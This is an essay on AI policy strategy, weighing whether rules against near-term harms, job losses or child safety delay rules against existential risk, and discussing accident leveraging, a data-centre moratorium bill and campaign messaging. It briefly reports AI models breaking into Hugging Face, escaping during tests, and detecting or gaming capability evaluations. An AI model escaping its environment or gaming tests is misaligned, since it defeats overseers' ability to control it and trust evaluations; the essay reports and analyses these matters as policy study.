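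Every bill that Congress has not passed by early January expires, including KOSA, the House's child-safety package and, if anyone has formally introduced it, the June draft. Supporters of child-safety rules and of frontier AI rules will both have to start again with new committee chairs.

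## Whether preventing accidents and job losses removes useful warnings

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, senators were negotiating over a federal power to block unsafe AI models. If legislators act mainly after something has gone wrong, a rule that succeeds in preventing nearer harms could delay rules against existential risk, because it would also prevent the incidents that might have persuaded governments to pass them.

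### Accidents as a route to a ban

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) make this argument in *AI Survival Stories*, which describes four ways humanity might survive AI. The science may be too hard for anyone to build a system powerful enough to destroy humanity. Humanity may ban the research. Powerful systems may have no goals that lead them to destroy people. Or people may be able to detect and disable any system that has such goals.

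A ban is hard to achieve because people disagree about whether AI is an existential threat, governments and companies want its benefits, and nobody wants to stop while rivals carry on. An accident could convince people of the danger. It could also help rivals coordinate by giving them something obvious to ban together, such as the ability that caused the accident.

To show how preventing an accident might do harm, Cappelen and his colleagues imagine an AI system able to destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so the city survives and nobody intervenes in AI development. AI companies then build a more powerful system, which gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They argue that much safety research therefore has a "hidden opportunity cost", because it makes a ban less likely. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means using an accident that has already happened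 to push for a ban.

They apply this to regulation too. Licensing, which requires a company to get approval before it releases a model, prevents more accidents than liability does. They suggest that people who hope for a ban after an accident may have reason to prefer liability, and that these people should hold the whole industry responsible for an accident, not just a few bad companies.

The city example works only if nobody reacts to a very close call. But Cappelen and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban, and an AI system that tried to destroy a city and failed would be about as alarming as a near-accident can be. A law requiring companies to stop and report such attempts would keep much of the warning while preventing the city's destruction.

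They do not claim that every accident should happen. Preventing one spares its victims and may hardly change the chance of a ban. But under some assumptions, the expected loss of life from preventing an accident is so large that hardly any accident is worth preventing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident would raise the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and that a ban would lower the chance of extinction by 20 points. Preventing the accident then raises the chance of extinction by 0.2 points, which for eight billion people is an expected loss of 16 million lives.

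One accident could just as well lower the chance of a ban by a percentage point as raise it. Samin, for example, expects unexplained incidents to make governments invest in AI themselves, which would make a ban less likely. Nobody can estimate the effect of one accident to within a percentage point, so the calculation is no reason to let one happen.

### Which accidents would be enough

Small accidents are likely but probably won't lead to a ban, while an accident that killed half of humanity surely would, but is much less likely. According to Cappelen and his colleagues, to lead to a ban, an accident must also clearly have been caused by the AI system, and people must not be able to tell themselves that a small change to the system would have prevented it.

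The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to meet all of these conditions. AI models clearly carried it out, but it injured nobody, and OpenAI seemed to have an obvious remedy, which was to isolate its tests better and monitor them.

The precedents for accidents curbing a technology are mixed. The paper credits the Hindenburg disaster with ending the development of airships. It also says that nobody has built an American nuclear power plant from scratch since the meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, although the accident injured no one. That example is weaker than it looks, because American utilities had been cancelling orders for reactors since the mid-1970s, and two new reactors at an existing plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024. Cars keep getting bigger even though, as the paper acknowledges, they kill more than a million people a year.

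In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that an accident will provide a useful warning. Companies that profit from an AI system can dismiss a few deaths as a technical glitch, and after an accident that nearly kills everyone, it may be too late to regain control. The most dangerous systems might also give no warning, behaving well until they are strong enough to win. If so, rules against small accidents have no useful warnings to remove, which weakens the case that such rules backfire.

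Some dangers may build up without any alarming event. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares this to the years before a financial crisis. Banks held less and less cash in reserve, but any bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing failed badly enough to bring stricter rules. If people hand more and more of the economy to AI without a serious failure, regulators may learn more from testing how well society would cope with a shock than from waiting for one.

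### The ethics of letting accidents happen

Vredenburgh also imagines a regulator who fears extinction but sees no chance of passing a ban, and so enforces safety law loosely in the hope that an accident will change people's minds. This would use the accident's victims merely as a means to protect everyone else, which many moral theories forbid. A regulator who loosened the rules to help the economy, without wanting an accident, would not be using anyone this way. But then nobody would be trying to cause an accident of the right size, and survival would depend largely on luck.

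Sterri and Skjelbred similarly object that anyone who lets accidents happen accepts serious harm now for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They think the original paper needed an argument for accepting that harm but gave none.

In replies to critics published in December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues deny that they support causing accidents. They want to put more effort into what happens after an accident. They also deny that they support allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense, in which someone allows an accident if others would ordinarily expect them to help and they know they could have prevented it.

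This is a good defence of a campaigner who has a draft bill ready for the day after an accident, but it works less well for their advice on regulation. People expect legislators to protect them, and a legislator who chose liability over licensing because licensing prevents more accidents would be allowing those accidents in nearly the sense the reply describes. There are better reasons to choose liability, such as keeping compliance costs low for harmless products, and they don't depend on the argument about warnings.

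### Unemployment instead of accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred would also like a lasting ban, though they use "ban" broadly enough to include a temporary halt. They think job losses are a more promising way to get one. If AI replaced workers quickly, many people would be unemployed while they retrained, and some would see no point in retraining for a job that AI might take next. Mass unemployment is hard to dismiss as a glitch. It could also win support for a ban from trade unions and small business owners, who might never join a campaign about extinction.

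The plan depends on a sudden shock. If automation is gradual, people find work in other industries and governments can calm them with small concessions. Workers who lose their jobs one at a time may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write, "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They therefore suggest that, in the short run, it might make sense to speed up automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI, and payments like a universal basic income.

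According to the backfire claim, a law that helped people through job losses from AI would remove the anger that might otherwise have stopped AI research. An income paid to everyone out of taxes on AI companies would also give voters a financial interest in those companies' growth, much as Germany's renewable energy companies had an interest in keeping their subsidies.

Sterri and Skjelbred also consider a ban on businesses replacing workers with AI. They expect the ban to have weak support, because it would come before most people had felt any harm, and they think AI research would continue under it. Investors could fund more powerful systems while working to overturn the ban. When it ended, companies would release those systems all at once, with less experience of how they behave, and the shock to employment would be larger.

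This is hard to reconcile with their answer to another objection, that dangerous AI may arrive before mass unemployment does. They reply that AI companies need products that make money, or investors will stop paying for research. If so, a ban on deployment would cut off the money and slow the research. Both claims can hold only if investors expect the ban to be short or if, as with strict release rules, the systems are valuable enough inside the companies that build them to keep investors paying.

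The paper acknowledges that its plan has dangers. Unemployed experts might help terrorists misuse AI. Angry voters might choose authoritarian leaders who cooperate less with other countries, which would make a worldwide ban harder to get. Campaigners who had done nothing to protect jobs would also have little credibility with workers. As a solution, the paper proposes dividing the AI safety movement into people who speed up automation and people who organise the resulting anger. It concedes that this strategy might fail if the public found out, which would be difficult to prevent because the plan has been published in a philosophy journal.

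They consider this less wrong than exploiting accidents, because most people accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives them fair notice, and because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. Those reasons justify automating a job but not blocking help for the person who loses it, and blocking help is the part of the plan that bears on near-term rules.

Cappelen and his colleagues call the idea very interesting but doubt that it would work. They know of no good example of labour unrest permanently banning automation in an industry. The Luddites, who fought textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. Their best counterexample is New Jersey, where an old law inspired partly by fears for jobs still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol. Discontented workers in the United States also have little influence over Chinese AI policy. And businesses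 find AI harder to give up the more they depend on it, so rapid automation could make a ban less likely even as it increased support for one.

### What the employment studies of 2026 found

The plan requires a fast and widespread shock, but the best recent evidence shows something slower. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers and found no economy-wide job loss. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones.

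That 19% is the gap between two groups of occupations, not a fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19% below parity. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the other occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months.

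Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't establish how much of it AI caused. The pattern remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates, but the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used.

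The pattern in France looks similar. *Generative AI* (2026), a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, this amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

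Other countries show even less sign of AI job losses. A Statistics Canada study in November found little evidence that AI was to blame for a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe, so any effect should show up there early. Researchers compared young Norwegians in more and less exposed occupations and found no evidence that AI had made them particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

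This is close to the gradual change that Sterri and Skjelbred say prevents people from organising. If one company dismisses a thousand workers on the same day, they know who did it and can protest together, but graduates who don't get interviews may never learn that AI was a cause. The differences between countries also make it harder to imagine workers everywhere demanding the same ban.

The evidence also makes the backfire claim about job laws hard to apply for now. Laws on notice and severance pay protect people who already have jobs, while most of the change so far affects people who were looking for one. Such laws can't be calming much anger about AI if few people have lost a job to it. That could change quickly, because AI systems have improved a great deal even since June, when the American data end. Sterri and Skjelbred also point out that people may mobilise before they lose their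 jobs, because they expect to lose them.

### Whether incidents changed American policy

The escapes and break-ins of 2026 are a rough test of the claim about accidents. They were small, real and widely reported, and no rule aimed at nearer harms had prevented them.

President Trump's views seemed to shift that autumn. He made his "hoax" remark on 14 September, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), and signed the voluntary safety accord on 29 September. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Early in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

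The attack on Hugging Face seems unlikely to have changed the president's mind, because he made the "hoax" remark about two months after it. Something in the three weeks after that remark may have mattered more. In September, Google disclosed its own break-ins, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the midterm elections were close. Any of these could have influenced him, and we can't know whether he would have changed his mind without the incidents.

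It is also unclear how much policy changed. The accord was voluntary, and creating a task force imposed no legal requirements. The task force leader's job makes Samin's lesser worry relevant, since Samin fears that talk of a dangerous technology makes intelligence services want it. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

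California gives better evidence that incidents matter. A month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked for stricter state rules on almost exactly what had gone wrong. SB 813, the law on independent assessments, followed in September. A state senator had introduced it in early 2025, long before the escapes, so the incidents may have helped it pass but can't have prompted it.

The escapes led the European Commission to prepare investigations under an existing law, while talks in the US Senate stalled. No government responded by banning the training of more capable systems. The governments and companies that did respond proposed remedies for incidents of that kind, such as monitoring, security and outside assessment. This is what Cappelen and his colleagues would expect from accidents that look fixable.

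A rule that prevented incidents of this size would therefore have weakened the campaign for a ban only slightly, though it might have weakened the campaign for better monitoring more.

### Barnett's prediction that governments would respond

In late 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people who feared AI were wrong to assume governments would ignore the danger until it was too late. That year President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international AI safety summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement about extinction. Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI affected more of people's lives. He estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would require sensible checks for deception by the most powerful models before 2035.

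When governments acted on AI in 2023, it had done little harm and had barely affected the economy. Barnett thought they were reacting mainly to how impressive the new language models were. If he was right, accidents matter less than Cappelen and his colleagues suppose. A rule that prevents accidents does not make a model less impressive, so it would leave governments' main reason for acting in place. Critics replied at the time that people worried about extinction had worked hard to get that year's measures, so 2023 did not show what governments would do unprompted.

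The next three years went partly as Barnett expected. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic risk, and the EU began to enforce duties that cover loss of control. But at the federal level, Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the House approved its moratorium on state AI laws that year, even though AI systems had become far more capable since 2023. Barnett's deadline is still more than eight years away, but public attention does not make rules stricter every year.

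Barnett worried about hasty rules. His example was a 1998 US copyright law that forbids people to bypass copy protection even when they copy nothing illegally, which may have discouraged security research. He preferred rules that start modest and become stricter as evidence of danger grows, so his optimism depends on early rules not blocking later ones.

The warning also depends on people being able to see what AI can do. In 2023 anyone could try ChatGPT. If a strict rule on releases led companies to keep their best models in-house, voters and most legislators would not see what those models can do. Such a rule could remove more of the warning than one that prevented accidents.

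## Campaigning on jobs and children instead of extinction

Voters learn about AI partly from campaigners. A campaigner who fears extinction can talk about that, or about lost jobs and children harmed by chatbots, which more people already worry about. The choice affects how many people will support a new law and what the law is likely to contain.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcast ChinaTalk that if unemployment rose to 10% and voters blamed AI, they would demand limits on deploying it, not on developing it. They would be upset that AI systems were suddenly everywhere. Companies could still use their AI agents in-house to build better ones, and people who only wanted to protect jobs would have little reason to object.

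Even a rule made in response to a catastrophic danger can be too narrow. Leicht thinks the Trump administration designed its arrangements for advanced models too much around hacking, because the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos were what alarmed officials. Giving defenders early access to a model with those skills lets them repair software before criminals can attack it. Early access to a model that designs pathogens would help much less, because nobody could stockpile vaccines against every pathogen it might design.

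### Leading with jobs and children

The main evidence for leading with concrete harms comes from an October 2025 test by Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They then asked 1,063 people in the United States 15 questions each. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to.

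Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters, so some catastrophes are easier to campaign on than others.

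Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They did not test these explanations. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

A forced choice ranks messages but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is, so the lowest-ranked message can still persuade many people. The same paper cites polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Each theme's score also depends on only three messages, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw politics as the answer and often thought it was up to them to retrain,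 so the highest-scoring theme may produce fewer activists than expected from its score. The survey also predates the escapes and break-ins of 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

More importantly for the backfire claim, the test measured how people respond to messages, not which laws follow. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, which could later help prevent catastrophes. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one environmental agenda. But they call the outcome "contingent". Legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots or content warnings, which would calm the public without making regulators more capable. AI companies might also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

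The less hopeful outcome has been more common so far, because most of the popular AI laws govern particular uses. Among the measures Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, tests before release would also miss developers' internal use of their models, though audits and whistleblower protections could cover it.

The best argument for the strategy is that industry money may decide the outcome if the public stays quiet. Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded by investors and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Concern about children and musicians helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. There is also little sign that worrying about one AI risk makes people worry less about others, although Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested only whether fear of extinction reduces concern about nearer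 harms.

### Saying openly that AI could kill everyone

A campaigner can mislead people without saying anything false. A legislator who hears an expert warn that chatbots endanger children would want to know if the expert's main goal was to prevent extinction, because that goal affects which rules the expert recommends. If the legislator learns of that goal from someone else, the legislator will distrust the expert's advice on children too. This is partly why Samin expects amendments to be difficult.

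Campaigners should expect people to find out that their underlying concern is extinction. Leicht writes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that senior officials in the Trump administration watch who funds AI safety groups and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the major donors. Trippenbach and colleagues have published their strategy, so opponents can quote it.

The objection doesn't apply to campaigners who care about several dangers and say so. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction was his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Samin's revised view of outreach is similar.

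The nonprofit ControlAI has spoken openly to British politicians about extinction risk since November 2024. It says on its website that it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office, and that over 100 lawmakers support its campaign, many of whom it lists by name. ControlAI (2026) also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Most people would not expect so many politicians to publicly support a campaign about extinction, though those who agree to a meeting may be more sympathetic than the rest.

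The statement politicians sign is milder than the briefings. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A politician could sign it and still oppose a ban.

ControlAI won this support mainly in private meetings, so its success does not contradict the Seismic results. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails and that these brought in only five to ten parliamentary supporters, so each supporter took at least 1,000 emails. A message about extinction may persuade a legislator in an hour's conversation but still do badly in a petition.

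The campaign led to a bill in September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a proposal, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

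ControlAI had achieved much less in law. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and the first full debate on it, the second reading, was not due until 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. The 70 signatories were only about one in 20 members of the two houses. According to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), ministers were still struggling in October to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover. Parliament had meanwhile acted on a nearer harm with a 2025 law making it a crime to create fake intimate images of adults without their consent.

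Sobel's bill does improve on almost every law discussed so far by covering development, so a company could not comply by keeping a superintelligent system in-house. Its supporters had explained the danger of extinction before anyone drafted the bill, so they did not have to stretch a rule about something else to cover it. But the bill lacked the votes that child-safety laws often get, and those laws leave the larger danger untouched.

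### Keeping precise rules out of mass politics

Leicht thinks both kinds of public campaign are likely to go wrong. He expects AI to become a major political issue whatever campaigners do, but he doubts this will produce good safety rules. Once voters and politicians consider an issue important compared with others, its fate depends on the general political mood. Voters may blame AI for unemployment that has other causes, and support for a safety rule may rise or fall with inflation.

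He argues against a mass movement because he expects few people to march about loss of control alone. Organisers would also have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies. These causes are more popular and suggest simpler demands, so in time they would take over the movement. A legislator could then meet the public demand for AI regulation with a law that does nothing about extinction.

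Movements also find it hard to change their demands, because members see a change as betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union succeeded with one demand that never changed, but AI safety advocates have to keep revising theirs as the technology changes. A movement that had formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can count deaths to decide when to switch from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction has fallen. A movement might even celebrate when companies released fewer models, although the companies could be using the unreleased ones internally.

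Leicht also fears that funding a movement would discredit support that already exists. He thinks senators took the opposition to the 2025 moratorium seriously because they believed it was genuine. If AI safety donors had visibly organised it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it. Extreme statements by activists can also hurt more cautious groups. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman later said he regretted the wording.

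Leicht wants groups that each speak for one constituency, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation, instead of one broad movement. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Encode also co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, so a group can use the trust it earns on one issue to campaign on catastrophic risk. Meanwhile, specialists would negotiate treaties and rules for the most advanced systems, away from public attention.

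This does not entirely avoid the honesty problem. Leicht writes that narrow groups can provide "cloud cover and political muscle" in fights over AI policy. If people who fear extinction fund a group of artists mainly for that purpose, the artists and the legislators they meet may feel used when they find out. The arrangement is fair only if the group's members really want what it asks for and know who funds it.

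Leicht suggests that political donors on both sides use their money to discourage politicians from making AI safety a campaign issue. He admits that delaying the public's say "keeps me up, too", but he answers that voters elect representatives to work on hard problems and can judge the results afterwards. He would give officials until at least the 2028 presidential election to produce a body of work.

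That defence is reasonable for most laws, but, like Ball's case for reactive government, it is weaker when the danger is extinction. People excluded from a decision may also refuse to accept its costs, and a limit on AI development could be very expensive.

Quiet negotiation has a mixed record. The Trump administration had been committed to leaving AI alone, but senior members intervened after Mythos alarmed them and the banks. No mass movement was needed. The Senate's negotiations on frontier AI, however, stalled in September 2026. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI either way, and that whichever groups have organised will shape the result. McCoy expects Congress to leave out the concerns of people who fear extinction if they stay out of politics.

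### A moratorium on data centres

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill in March 2026 that combines all these concerns. A month earlier, he had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk from AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the bill with him and introduced it in the House in June.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed one or more laws that met three sets of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. It covers sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need.

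| Concern | What later laws would have to ensure | Effect on training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and unsafe products | The government approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" | None for a model that a company never releases |
| Jobs and wealth | Policies prevent job displacement, and the public shares in AI companies' wealth | Little, unless the policies protect AI companies' own researchers |
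| Energy and the environment | New centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment | Makes additional computing power more expensive |
| Local consent and labour | Communities can reject a centre, which must create union jobs and receive no subsidy | Prevents or delays some centres |

The bill's introductory findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. They also quote a call by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit the development of superintelligence. But the conditions contain no such prohibition. Only one condition mentions humanity's future, and it is about products that a company wants to release.

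The bill does not limit training in existing data centres. A company that uses a quarter of its computing power to train its next model could use four times as much by diverting the rest from customers and other research. If its computing power would otherwise have doubled every year, that would make up for two years of lost growth. The company would lose a great deal of income. It could also keep improving its methods, and so train a better model with the same chips.

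The moratorium would still slow AI development, probably by more each year. The ban on upgrades would make it hard to install newer chips, and construction would have to stop even on half-finished data centres. Companies could not easily move abroad, because the bill would ban exports of chips and other hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which at first would be nearly every country. Chinese companies could continue with the chips they already had and those made in China.

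A company short of chips might serve fewer customers and keep more of its AI in-house, as it might under strict release rules. That might protect some jobs but do little to prevent loss of control.

Leicht calls the bill "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea" and says even its would-be supporters now defend it mostly as a way to send a message. He thinks Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have turned against AI companies anyway, because opposing large corporations is central to their politics, and that safety advocates only sped this up. He wishes advocates had prepared better proposals for left-wing politicians to adopt, including on workers and redistribution. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* similarly argues that Congress should regulate AI itself instead of the data centers it runs in.

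### How the bill's supporters reply

The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) calls the bill a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" that would give democracy time to catch up. In an exchange published by Asterisk, a critic said that Sanders's public messages led with power costs, the environment and jobs. That is not true of this announcement, though it fits Ocasio-Cortez's remarks better, since she spoke about government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills before mentioning "the existential harm AI poses to our society".

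The bill joins its conditions for ending the moratorium with "and", so Congress would have to meet all of them. The newsletter Science and Power defends the bill's demands as realistic on the mistaken reading that any one of eight kinds of law would end the moratorium. If that reading were right, the bill would be worse for anyone worried about extinction, because a law on electricity prices would be enough to restart construction.

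McCoy and Sherman answer Leicht's criticism of movements more broadly, and their answer also applies to the bill. They think people who fear extinction are too few to win alone. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March drew at most a couple of hundred people, whereas Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities that had already enacted moratoriums on data centres. McCoy traces lost jobs, surveillance and data centres to one cause, the unaccountable power of the people who run AI companies. On this view, a coalition against that power is the best chance of getting extinction onto the agenda. A larger coalition could later demand a better bill, though this does not answer Leicht's complaint that the current one is badly designed.

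Another defence draws on Romer and Rosenthal's model. While the moratorium was in force, rejecting a safety bill would leave companies unable to build data centres, so they and their allies in Congress might accept much stricter rules than they would today. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of its conditions. And a Congress with enough votes to stop the whole industry from building could probably pass a strict safety law directly.

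LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no progress beyond committee for either version of the bill, and both will expire in early January. A new version may have better prospects, because Democrats will then control the House committee that received the bill. Frank Pallone, who was the committee's senior Democrat at the time, endorsed a national moratorium in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that midterm candidates of both parties were readier to support a pause on data centres than Democrats considering a 2028 presidential run. The candidates were responding to voters who had turned against the projects. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a moratorium but warns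 that presenting it in partisan terms could split local opponents, who include both Republicans and Democrats.

The most popular reasons for a moratorium are therefore the ones least connected with extinction, and public accounts of the bill already emphasise them. Daly's Associated Press report, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), opens by describing safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Sanders's announcement listed "the future of humanity" among the things that AI products must not threaten, but the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has "long-term economic and social stability" instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) itself still contains the original phrase. If a future sponsor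 deleted it, the bill would probably lose very little support from people who back it because of their electricity bills.

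## The time, staff and information that near-term rules can add

A halt to data centre construction would slow AI down, whatever the reason for the halt. Most near-term rules would hardly slow it, so their defenders rely on other benefits. A near-term law can pay for officials who understand AI, make companies tell those officials what their systems can do, and give the next legislature a law to extend. The law hasn't backfired if these benefits bring a rule against existential risk forward by more than lock-in and complacency delay it.

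### What Dickens expects from weak rules

Dickens discussed many of these benefits in his post of 8 June 2026. He thinks governments will need some regulations on the way to a global ban on superintelligent AI. For example, they could not enforce a ban without knowing who can build advanced systems, and to find out they would have to monitor AI developers or the chips that developers use.

He also thinks a government standards body could be useful. Companies would find it easier to adopt good safety practices if the body wrote them down, and lawmakers who later required oversight would have an obvious agency to give the job to. The body could also help work out which rules are worth passing.

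A later law could use tests of dangerous abilities to decide when its requirements apply, for example a duty to shut down any model that meets certain criteria. Dickens thinks many people in AI safety overrate these tests, because models can increasingly detect them and companies may train their models to pass. He still considers them one of the better requirements for a light-touch law.

He calls protection for whistleblowers a "free win", although he expects it to have only a small effect on the risk of extinction. He has lower hopes for incident reports because they depend on luck. There might be no incidents, or they might go unnoticed or come too late. He doesn't see what advance notice of large training runs would achieve unless governments also limited the training.

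Dickens thinks weak regulations are good and strong ones "a lot better". He would put extra effort into strong ones, partly because there may not be much time. But he calls his arguments "far from definitive" and sympathises with people who think weak regulations matter more right now.

Nearly everything on his list is a light safety rule, closer to SB 53 than to a law on jobs or children. A law on companion chatbots, for example, wouldn't help anyone find out who owns advanced chips. The post therefore supports near-term rules only where they include measures on his list, for example if a consumer protection law also protected whistleblowers at AI companies.

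Limits on chip exports are an exception, since the United States adopted them largely to hold back China's military. Dickens likes them because they slow AI development abroad and may make a pause easier to agree on. A commenter under the post objected that they make countries less willing to cooperate on AI. If so, they could delay the treaty Dickens wants most. The limits also may not affect when the first dangerous system appears if an American company builds it. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that American companies mostly feel pressure from one another.

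### Amending a law instead of writing one

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue that many of the steps needed against short-term harms are also first steps towards governing advanced AI. They say that once a law exists, legislators can respond to a new threat by amending it instead of starting from scratch. Samin predicts the opposite, that responding to a new threat will be harder once a law exists.

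Tokson and colleagues give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A government might require red teaming to prevent toxic outputs, but the same tests also show how easily people can manipulate the model, how it behaves in unfamiliar situations and how much dangerous information it contains. Officials who screened models for ordinary harms before release would also be more likely to notice a dangerous one. Tokson and colleagues think that getting an issue onto the agenda is the difficult part, and that politicians who take one AI risk seriously will be more open to others.

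Tokson and colleagues don't name a legislature that has extended a law in this way, although the EU had just done something similar by adding duties on general-purpose models to a bill about product safety. The argument works best for laws that regulate the models themselves. Tokson and colleagues want oversight at every stage from design to use, whereas most near-term AI laws cover one kind of use. Tennessee's law on copies of musicians' voices gives officials no reason to test a model, so it leaves a later legislature very little that it can use.

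### What three government agencies can do

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and companies give it access to leading models before release. It studies both whether AI can help people carry out cyberattacks and whether models could copy themselves or evade human control. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute tested over 30 models in about two years and at first shared the results mainly with the government and AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

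Britain's early focus on near-term harms did not create its AI safety institute, but it didn't prevent it either. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how British policy concentrated for years on bias and similar harms. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wrote that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence, and the government set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government founded a separate safety institute in 2023, after ChatGPT made catastrophic risks seem more plausible.

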